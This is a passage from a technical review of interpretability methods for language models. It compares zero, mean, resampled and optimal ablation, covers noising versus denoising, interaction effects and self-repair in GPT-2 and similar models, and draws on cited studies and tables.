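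In an online exchange, a reader asked Miller and colleagues whether mean ablation is just a way to approximate resampling with less compute. They replied that resampling takes no more compute, and that using a single donor biases the model towards one particular wrong output. The reader had been thinking of an average over all possible donors, which would cancel this bias but require many more runs. The mean can be a bad approximation even to that average. In the table, it gives an output of 2, while the average over donors gives 1.

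A mean over very few prompts has some of the same bias as a single donor. Miller and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' circuit keeps a larger share of the logit difference when the means are taken over more prompts, and that about four prompts are enough to reproduce the published 87%. They suspect that means over so few prompts still favour particular names, while means over larger samples only erase information.

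### The least loss any constant allows

Li and Janson define *optimal ablation* as replacing a component's activation with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x, a),\, M(x)\bigr)$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(x,a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. They find the constant numerically, starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

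No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. A random replacement that is independent of the input is a mixture of constants, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. The optimal constant also contains no information about the input, so any loss above its level comes from the choice of replacement value. Li and Janson attribute this excess loss to spoofing.

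They measured the excess on the indirect object task by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately.

| Replacement | Average loss per component | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
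| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, a better constant would remove about two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. The excess is much smaller for counterfactual ablation, as expected when donors differ from the receiver only in their names. But on average, counterfactual ablation causes about eight times as much loss as optimal ablation, so the excess must be large for a minority of components.

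The same pattern appears when the replacement affects many components at once. A *circuit* is a set of components, or of connections between them, that is thought to carry out a behaviour. Researchers usually test its *faithfulness*, or how well it reproduces the full model's performance, by ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task. When they used optimal constants to replace what was outside the circuit, the loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values.

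Li and Janson also compared the best circuits with the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, a circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-built circuit, while under the other methods even smaller circuits had 84 to 85% less. They count the smaller gap in favour of their method, because the hand-built circuit was based on a close study of the model and ought to score well. But fitted constants might also lower the loss of any reasonable circuit, which would narrow the gap between good and mediocre ones.

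### Where the choice changes the conclusion

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in the replacement value, in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, in the token positions they covered, and in several other ways. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit partly in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the share of the logit difference that the circuit kept rose from 87% to nearly 150%. In a tiny model that completes Python documentation, switching from resampled to mean values sharply raised the score of a circuit defined by its connections.

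Later work found similar swings in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected circuits by replacing the remaining connections with activations from a corrupted prompt. Two of these circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, had zero accuracy on the documentation task when tested with mean replacements, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The study suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of connections ablated. In *Through the Looking Glass*, keeping only the chosen circuit preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases when zeros replaced everything else and in 3% when resampled values did. The higher figure is no more trustworthy, because zeroing the rest of the model also removes components that work against the right answer.

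The choice of replacement value can determine whether an effect appears at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from different groups of inputs and tested whether each did better on its own group. With resampled values, each did better by a small but statistically significant margin in every model. With means, the margin was not significant in any model. With zeros, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialization.

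An independent researcher encountered the problem in 2026 while tracing a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream into many signals, each active on few inputs. The researcher ablated the attention heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 sequences with a repetition and recorded how the feature's activity changed.

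| Head ablated | Change with zero | Change with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the source of the feature under zero ablation, but no head in the layer does under mean ablation, where the largest change comes from a head that did not stand out under zero ablation. The disagreement was specific to this feature. Another feature, which responded to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% under both zero and mean ablation of head 6.

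Replacing head 3's output with its mean doesn't rule out that the head drives the feature, although the researcher regarded this as the better test. The mean came from the test sequences, which all contained a repetition. If head 3 sends a similar signal whenever a word repeats, part of that signal remains in the mean and continues to drive the feature. A mean taken over matched sequences without repetitions would help settle the question.

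The published code raises another doubt about the result, because it applies the edit to the output of the whole attention layer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows that a layer has normally mixed its heads together by this point, so overwriting part of the output doesn't isolate one head. On a copying task, effects measured this way barely correlated with those from a correct single-head ablation (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. The code does address heads individually, so the experiment may have kept them separate, but confirming that would require rerunning it.

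Replacement values also affect transplants when they are used to corrupt the run that receives the activation. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on factual sentences in GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject's tokens with a fitted constant instead of adding the usual random noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas with noise no window of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Both versions transplanted the same activations and differed only in how the receiving run was corrupted.

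### Where the choice matters little

Other comparisons show much better agreement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablated the circuits of six tasks in five models, first with zeros and then with means over corrupted prompts. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit. For circuits from the study's main search method, ablation lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size, by an average of 56% of normal accuracy with zeros and 59% with means.

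The agreement was weaker for circuits of individual neurons, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 for the two search methods. In the two Llama models, the excess damage for one of these methods was 0.48 and 0.49 with zeros, but 0.39 and 0.36 with means. The study's broad conclusions about how specific circuits are to their tasks held under both ablations. This supports those conclusions, but single heads may not show the same agreement. Removing dozens of components at once may ruin a task whatever replaces them, which would make the two ablations look alike.

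Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, offer an explanation for why zero and mean ablation often have similar effects. They ablated random sets of neurons inside the attention layers of four models and found that most such neurons have activations roughly symmetric around zero. Their means are therefore close to zero, which makes the two ablations nearly the same intervention. In a vision transformer with half of these neurons ablated, accuracy fell from 80.32% to 48.65% with either method. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 60.05% to 48.03% with zeros and 49.71% with means.

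Resampling did far worse in Mistral, leaving between 17.93% and 27.01%. But the donors were strings of random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which differ more from ordinary input than the matched prompts used in circuit studies. The result shows that unsuitable donors can do a lot of damage, but it is weaker evidence about resampling from the task itself.

Changing the replacement value sometimes changes the sizes of the effects but not how components rank. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first-layer MLP ranked first for factual recall in GPT-2 small with both zero and mean replacement.

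### Which value to use

Some researchers hold that each question has one correct ablation. In the exchange with Miller and colleagues, a reader argued that zeros are the right choice for reproducing a behaviour from scratch, and Miller and colleagues agreed that they had meant this when they wrote that the ablation "determines the task". In their view, zeros suit a search for everything the indirect object task requires, including the decision to output a name, while means suit a search for the part that picks the right name. Another reader objected that a mean over web text should work about as well as zeros for the first search, and Miller and colleagues accepted the correction. Researchers therefore need to state the reference set as well as the type of ablation to specify which question they are asking.

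The best evidence for this position comes from models whose correct circuits researchers know in advance. Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic search methods on tiny transformers compiled from short programs, with rather weak results. Miller and colleagues noticed that the reference circuits contained every connection needed when the rest were replaced with zeros, while the search methods used resampled values. Some necessary information was the same on every input, so resampling did not change it, and the search methods could omit the connections that carried it. Two of the methods also ablated whole components, although the reference circuits consisted of connections. When Miller and colleagues removed both mismatches, all three methods recovered the reference circuits perfectly.

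A study's question is seldom precise enough to settle every choice of replacement value. A researcher who resamples several components must decide, for instance, whether to take all their values from one donor or use a different donor for each. *Causal scrubbing* treats these options as tests of subtly different but reasonable hypotheses. Researchers may also be tempted to choose whichever value gives the clearest result. *Thinking Sparks!* used zeros partly because the practical forms of mean ablation barely distinguished its groups of heads. Because zero ablation can show only that the heads are necessary under complete removal, the paper limits its claim to that.

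Running several ablations as a robustness check avoids dependence on one arbitrary replacement value, and in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* it exposed an effect that depended on resampling. Agreement between ablations is weaker evidence when their replacement values are nearly equal, as zeros and means are for many attention neurons. The results can also differ without any error, because the ablations may measure different things. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to low-resource languages, used zeros to check results obtained with means. In Llama-3B, removing the selected heads still did more damage than removing a comparison group. But keeping only the comparison group also preserved much of the model's accuracy, which the study attributes to redundancy or to the removal of interfering heads. Such a check is most informative when the researcher has said beforehand which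 results should agree.

Li and Janson propose making the optimal constant the standard, and it has the strongest theoretical case for measuring deletion. It still depends on the task's inputs and on the loss, and it doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because a component that always sends a strong signal may have no neutral value. Li and Janson also concede that fitted constants could activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for a task. They consider this unlikely on complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but GPT-2 small has eight backup name movers for the indirect object task alone.

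Ablation with the optimal constant also can't detect a contribution that never varies. For the fixed bias of −2 in the additive model, the optimal constant is −2 and the ablation has no effect, whereas zero ablation flips the answer. Under Li and Janson's definitions, that whole effect would count as spoofing, although it comes from losing a contribution the model had on every input. Zero is the right value for testing whether the model needs that contribution, even though its loss is larger. To test whether a component can carry one prompt's answer into another, a researcher has to measure spoofing, which requires a transplant.

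## Necessity, sufficiency and interaction

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a transplant can test either sufficiency or necessity, depending on its direction. Denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Two transplants of the same component can therefore give different results, so it is only partly right to say, as researchers often do, that ablation shows whether a component is necessary and transplantation shows whether it is sufficient.

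### Necessary or sufficient given what

Both words are incomplete until we say what the rest of the model is doing. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt, and $M(a)$ the activation of component $M$ on the clean prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the scores from four runs:

- $Y(a)$ is the score on the clean prompt.
- $Y(a')$ is the score on the corrupted prompt.
- $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the score after noising, when the model reads the clean prompt but the component has its corrupted activation.
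- $Y(a', M(a))$ is the score after denoising, when the model reads the corrupted prompt but the component has its clean activation.

The clean activation is *necessary* for the right answer, given the clean prompt, if the model gives that answer in the clean run but not after noising. It is *sufficient*, given the corrupted prompt, if the model does not give that answer in the corrupted run but does after denoising. In both tests, components further downstream can respond to the change. Whether the activation counts as necessary also depends on the replacement value.

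Ablation and noising, which is a transplant, both fit the definition of necessity because they change the clean run. A single run can support claims of both necessity and sufficiency. Wang and colleagues reversed the model's preference by replacing the outputs of four S-inhibition heads. This showed that the original outputs were necessary for "Mary" and that the new ones were sufficient for "John" in a model otherwise running on the original sentence.

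Judea Pearl, whose theory of causality underlies much of this work, defined necessity and sufficiency as probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. For a component, we can estimate the first as the share of correct clean runs that noising makes incorrect, and the second as the share of failed corrupted runs that denoising corrects. The two estimates come from different runs, so they need not agree.

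The verdict also depends on which outcome the researcher measures. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that causal dependence is not always transitive. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling down the mountain, and survives because he ducks, but he would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, one component can be necessary for another's activation without being necessary for the model's answer.

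Mueller's language-model example is a circuit in Pythia-70M, a very small model, that continues numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature for the next item in a sequence, but no earlier features that would explain how the model computes it. Mueller then repeated the search, using that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer. This search found earlier features that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

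### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement between noising and denoising with an imaginary circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. Suppose A and B are both on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run. The table shows C's value in the four runs when a researcher transplants A. The last row adds an ADDER gate, in which C is the average of its inputs.

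| Gate | Clean run | Corrupted run | After noising A | After denoising A | Effect of noising | Effect of denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the AND gate, noising A turns C off, but denoising A has no effect because B is still off. In the OR gate, noising A has no effect because B keeps C on, but denoising A is enough to turn C on. The same is true of B, so noising identifies both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Zero ablation gives the same results as noising because A's corrupted value is zero. Ablation and denoising therefore give opposite results for every input in both gates, although both tests work correctly.

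A positive denoising result can also leave out most of a mechanism. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects what the head did. Noising shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both words.

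Heimersheim and Nanda describe what denoising finds as a cross-section of the circuit, not the whole circuit. In the extreme case, transplanting the entire final residual stream always restores the answer, but we learn nothing from this about how the model produced it.

In these gates, noising A and denoising B both leave A off and B on. Testing whether one part is necessary therefore also tests whether the other is sufficient. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* extends this idea to a subcircuit and its "environment", the rest of the model. Besides the usual two tests, it transplants the environment. A subcircuit is *complete* if a clean environment cannot restore the behaviour without it, and *independent* if the behaviour survives in a corrupted environment.

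In the post's toy network, several subcircuits had perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. Only the tests of the environment identified a single best set of components, and even they could not distinguish between versions of that set with different connections. Transplanting the environment can give new information because the overwritten part stays fixed while the other part recomputes its activations in response.

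Automatic searches for circuits have the same limitations as the interventions they use. Many apply noising to one connection at a time and permanently remove any connection whose replacement changes little. Chen and colleagues show why the result then depends on the order of the search. At an OR gate with inputs A and B, replacing A first has no effect, so the search removes it. Replacing B then has a large effect because A is already gone, so the search keeps B. In the opposite order, the search would keep A and remove B. Either circuit reproduces the behaviour but contains only half of the gate.

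Chen and colleagues also repeated their searches with different random seeds. Circuits found with noising alone varied more than circuits found with both noising and denoising. On the indirect object task, with 1,000 connections per circuit, two noising-only circuits had on average about 22 more differences between them than two combined circuits when the search tested connections one by one, and 90 more when the method learned which connections to keep. Removing a combined circuit also did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, as we would expect if noising misses spare inputs. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a paper on circuits in post-training, uses the same combination to separate the three kinds of gate.

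### Overdetermination and preemption

An OR gate with both inputs on is a case of *overdetermination*, in which an effect has several causes that are each sufficient. In a standard example from philosophy that Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so a test of necessity suggests that neither throw was a cause. Two neurons that can each push a third close to its maximum are a similar case.

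The philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause covers this case. He defined a cause as an *INUS condition*, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit cannot start a house fire without oxygen and something to burn, and a dropped cigarette could have started the fire instead. But the short circuit was a necessary part of one set of circumstances that was sufficient for a fire.

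Suzy's throw also qualifies as a cause, because the throw and the bottle's position were together enough to break the bottle, and the position alone was not. By this definition, a component is a cause if it belongs to some sufficient set of components that would not be sufficient without it. Such a set is hard to find because the number of possible sets doubles with each additional component.

In *preemption*, one cause prevents another from acting. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. Mueller gives backup heads as one example in language models, and writes that ablating single components would find the first cause but not the second. This is true only if the second cause makes up for part of the loss. If it takes over completely, ablating the first has no effect on the answer.

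Denoising can in principle distinguish the two situations. If both causes were active in the clean run, transplanting either one restores the behaviour. If the first cause suppressed the second, the second's clean activation carries no signal, and transplanting it does not restore the behaviour.

Mueller recommends ablating active components and inserting high activations into inactive ones, then counting a component as a cause if either test has an effect. This would find the inputs of simple AND and OR gates, but it would not show how those inputs combine.

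It is unclear how often strict overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that effects usually add up enough for each component to make a measurable difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found a partial case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

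Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, so each MLP matters more when the other is gone. The excess was similar whether the replacement values were means or activations from corrupted prompts, so that choice does not explain it. But ablating either MLP alone still had a clear effect, whereas turning off one of two active inputs to a perfect OR gate would have none.

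### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing gates with quantities that apply to any score. Denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

Noising measures the *natural indirect effect*:

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

The difference between them is the *interaction*:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

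The names vary between papers, and Pearl's term for the PIE was "natural indirect effect". The interaction measures how much more the component's clean activation adds when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt. In the table of gates, it is +1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 for the ADDER gate.

The total difference between the two prompts, $Y(a) - Y(a')$, is the PIE plus the effect of changing everything except the component, plus the interaction. Noising includes the whole interaction in the component's effect, while denoising leaves it out.

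Residual connections make interaction almost unavoidable in a transformer. A transplant replaces what one head writes to the residual stream but does not change the *bypass*, which is what earlier layers and other heads in the same layer have written. Later layers read the sum of the two, and because those layers are nonlinear, the effect of changing one part usually depends on the other.

For a smooth downstream computation, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

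$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the difference in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ is the difference in the bypass. The matrix $\bar{H}$ contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how curved the later computation is.

Suppose the later layers multiply a number $m$ from the component by a number $b$ from the bypass, and both go from 0 to 1. The mixed second derivative of $mb$ is 1, so the interaction is 1, as in the AND gate. The OR gate corresponds to $m + b - mb$, whose mixed second derivative is −1.

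By the formula, the interaction is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unaffected. It is also zero if the effects of the changes in the component and the bypass add, as they always do when the downstream computation is affine.

To find out how much interaction alters the ranking of attention heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head with both noising and denoising. These are some of the rank correlations between the two measures:

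| Task and model | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word is singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | The names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, GPT-2 small | A pronoun changes | 0.603 |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
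| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Later year, GPT-2 XL | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the similarity of the prompts, which keeps $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ small. Symmetry may be another reason. If a set of prompts contains every pair in both orders, the singular sentence is sometimes the clean one and sometimes the corrupted one. Exchanging the two prompts reverses the sign of the score and turns noising into denoising, so the interaction keeps its size but changes sign. It therefore averages to zero over the set, even if it is large on every pair. Prompts that differ only in number or in the order of the names are nearly interchangeable in this way, so their high correlations do not prove that interaction is small on individual pairs.

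Transformers compiled from short programs, like those Miller and colleagues used to test search methods, contain little interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found almost no interaction in 99 of them, for any component or pair of inputs. The compiler stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A search method's success on these models is therefore weak evidence that it can handle interaction in a trained model.

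### Interaction in the indirect object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then examined the individual heads of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. The table shows the effects on the logit difference for some of these heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
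| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of the 144 heads under denoising but twelfth under noising. Head 9.6 falls from second to 142nd, because replacing its clean output with a corrupted one raises the logit difference. The S-inhibition head 8.6 rises from 133rd under denoising to first under noising.

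The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads contribute mainly through interaction. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising. Most have a PIE very close to zero, and the largest in magnitude is −0.142, for head 0.1.

These heads help the model detect that a name occurs twice, but the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name. It normally contains neither "Mary" nor "John", because Vaidyanathan and colleagues drew new names for it. A name mover's clean output already contains information about "Mary", but a signal about repetition cannot make later heads copy a name that is not in the sentence. The heads' low denoising scores therefore result from the corrupted prompt and do not show that the model can do without them.

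Noising has a similar limitation with other prompts. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, all four induction heads fall out of the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names.

Components replaced together can also interact with each other. For two heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the *cross-interaction* as the loss from replacing both minus the sum of the losses from replacing each alone. For the simple gates, its sign is the opposite of INT's. Replacing either input of an AND gate gives a loss of 1, and so does replacing both, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 2 = −1. For an OR gate it is +1, because replacing one input alone has no effect and replacing both gives a loss of 1.

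The S-inhibition heads get information about repetition from the nine earlier heads. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of those nine had a negative cross-interaction, as we would expect from such a chain. The cross-interaction was positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. Replacing head 8.6, for instance, roughly halved the harm done by each negative name mover. But the negative name movers and the repetition heads both have a positive INT, so we cannot tell from a single head's INT which kind of relationship it has with the others.

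Cross-interaction can be large enough to make a bigger intervention less harmful. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, replacing all the heads did less damage than replacing only the circuit heads. Whether the heads outside the circuit help the model depends on the state of the circuit. They raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs are corrupted. Faithfulness tests replace the outside heads while keeping the circuit intact, so they measure only the first effect.

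Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against removing interaction from the scores, because ranking heads by PIE would exclude the repetition heads, just as ranking them by NIE undervalues some of the name movers. They would rather report interaction as a finding, as epidemiologists do. For example, one study of Finnish military personnel linked alcohol to more infections with a stomach bacterium in younger people and fewer in older people. An average over both groups would hide this difference. In a language model, a large interaction is a warning that a component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components.

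Interpreting the sign and size of an interaction is harder. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could do this because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by hand, partly by ablating groups of them, and because the groups have unusually distinct functions. In a circuit that spreads its functions over many components, one interaction value could reflect several relationships at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that measuring interaction may guide a search through combinations of components but cannot replace it.

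The effects also vary widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs was greater than the size of its mean. An average over 1,000 pairs can be precise and still poorly predict a head's effect on any one prompt.

### Necessity on a single prompt

The difference between averages and single cases is central to an argument by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They use Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions, which has three levels:

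- *Association:* does A tend to occur with B?
- *Intervention:* does changing A change B?
- *Counterfactual:* in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?

Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the second level. It shows that replacing some activations changes the output on average over a set of prompts. They call such activations a *control handle* because a researcher can use them to change the behaviour. They argue that necessity belongs on the third level, because it is a claim that the output on a given input would have been different without those activations. Calling the activations *the* mechanism is a further claim, since other parts of the model could perhaps produce the same behaviour.

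Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often papers go beyond their evidence. About half used wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence supported. This share is a rough estimate, because a language model made the initial judgements under human supervision.

The argument is persuasive about averages, but it makes necessity on a single prompt sound harder to test than it is. Counterfactuals about people are difficult to test because nobody can rerun the same case. Rerunning is easy in a neural network, a point that Mueller, also an author of the position paper, had made in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. A researcher can keep the prompt and weights the same, change one activation and see what the model produces. For a stated replacement value, noising on one prompt therefore tests whether the original activation was necessary on that prompt.

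Joshi and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a counterfactual requires deciding what stays fixed. In a transformer, the researcher can let later heads respond to the change or hold them at their original outputs, and the two choices may give different results. The researcher must also choose a replacement value, although Joshi and colleagues write the absence of a set of activations as zero.

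Claims about concepts are even harder to test. If someone says that honesty was necessary for an answer, it is not obvious which change to the activations would remove only honesty. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching amounts to a proper counterfactual, but they support testing with both denoising and noising in practice.

### How one study measures both

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, define the two words differently from Heimersheim and Nanda. They studied how Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". Let $b$ be the original sentence and $s$ the same sentence with a plural subject instead of a singular one, or the reverse. The score $G$ is the average log probability of the verb that fits $b$ minus that of the verb that fits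 $s$. For a component or circuit $C$, they define

$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}} \qquad\qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

Here $G^b$ and $G^s$ are the scores when the model runs on $b$ and $s$ without intervention. The other two scores come from runs on $b$ in which the researchers replace $C$'s activations with their means or with their values on $s$. Necessity is 100% if mean ablation removes the model's preference between the verbs. Sufficiency is 100% if the transplant changes the score to $G^s$.

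Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head that was 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. The head alone was 67% necessary and 68% sufficient. They also tracked how many neurons at the subject's position were needed for both scores to reach 50%. In most of the models they studied, this number fell during training even after the model had learned to choose the right verb.

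Both measures intervene on the original sentence and differ only in the replacement value. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, both are closer to tests of necessity, because neither restores an answer in a corrupted run. However, the choice between noising and denoising should matter little on this set. The average scores on the two versions are +3.48 and −3.48, as they would be if the set contained every pair in both orders. In that case, noising and denoising would have the same average effect.

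The two percentages are also less independent than their names suggest. In the additive model, ablation with the mean over equal numbers of singular and plural sentences moves the score half as far as the transplant does. When $G^s = -G^b$, the formula for necessity also divides by a number half as large, so the two percentages must be equal. The head's percentages are nearly equal, at 67% and 68%.

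A clear gap between necessity and sufficiency would suggest that the additive model doesn't hold. For the whole circuit, the gap is widest on simple sentences with nothing between the subject and the verb, where necessity is 67% and sufficiency is 78%.

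## Compensation after an ablation

When a researcher ablates a component, other components may change their outputs, which is one reason a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. If these changes make up for part of the loss, researchers call the process *self-repair*. An important component can look dispensable because of self-repair or because of static redundancy, in which spare components keep producing what they produced before.

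### The freezing test

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing two changes. One is the change in the right answer's logit after an ablation. The other is the change in the component's *direct effect* (DE), the part of the logit that comes straight from the component's own output in the residual stream:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

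Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The same subtraction works for the logit difference. In the TransformerLens demo, head L9H9 contributed 2.99 directly, but ablating it lowered the logit difference by only 0.63, so the rest of the model compensated for 2.36, or nearly four fifths of the head's direct contribution.

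To find out which components compensate for the ablated head, a researcher can ablate it again while *freezing* other components at their outputs from the intact run. If the loss is larger than in the first ablation, changes in those components' outputs had been compensating. If the loss is the same, those changes had not been compensating, and the explanation may be static redundancy or a default answer.

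A toy example shows why this test is necessary. Suppose a component outputs 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a second component behaves in one of three ways:

- *Static redundancy:* it produces the same output as the first, and the model's score is the larger of the two.
- *Self-repair:* it outputs 0 while the first component works normally, but supplies the missing 2 if the first is ablated on the clean prompt. The score is the sum.
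- *Erasure:* it outputs the negative of whatever the first component outputs. The score is again the sum.

The last two come from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). The score on the corrupted prompt is 0 in all three cases.

| Case | Clean run | First component ablated | First ablated, second frozen | Corrupted run with the first component's clean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
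| Static redundancy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-repair | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Ablation has no effect in cases of erasure, self-repair or redundancy. Adding a transplant identifies erasure, but the clean output restores the score in both self-repair and redundancy, which only freezing can distinguish.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair when they ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small and other heads then contributed more to the right name. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, but the group is mixed, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out. Wang and colleagues included heads whose direct effect after the ablation passed a 2% threshold they called arbitrary, and only four of the eight behave like name movers.

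Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation, since a model trained with parts switched off at random might learn backups for them. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

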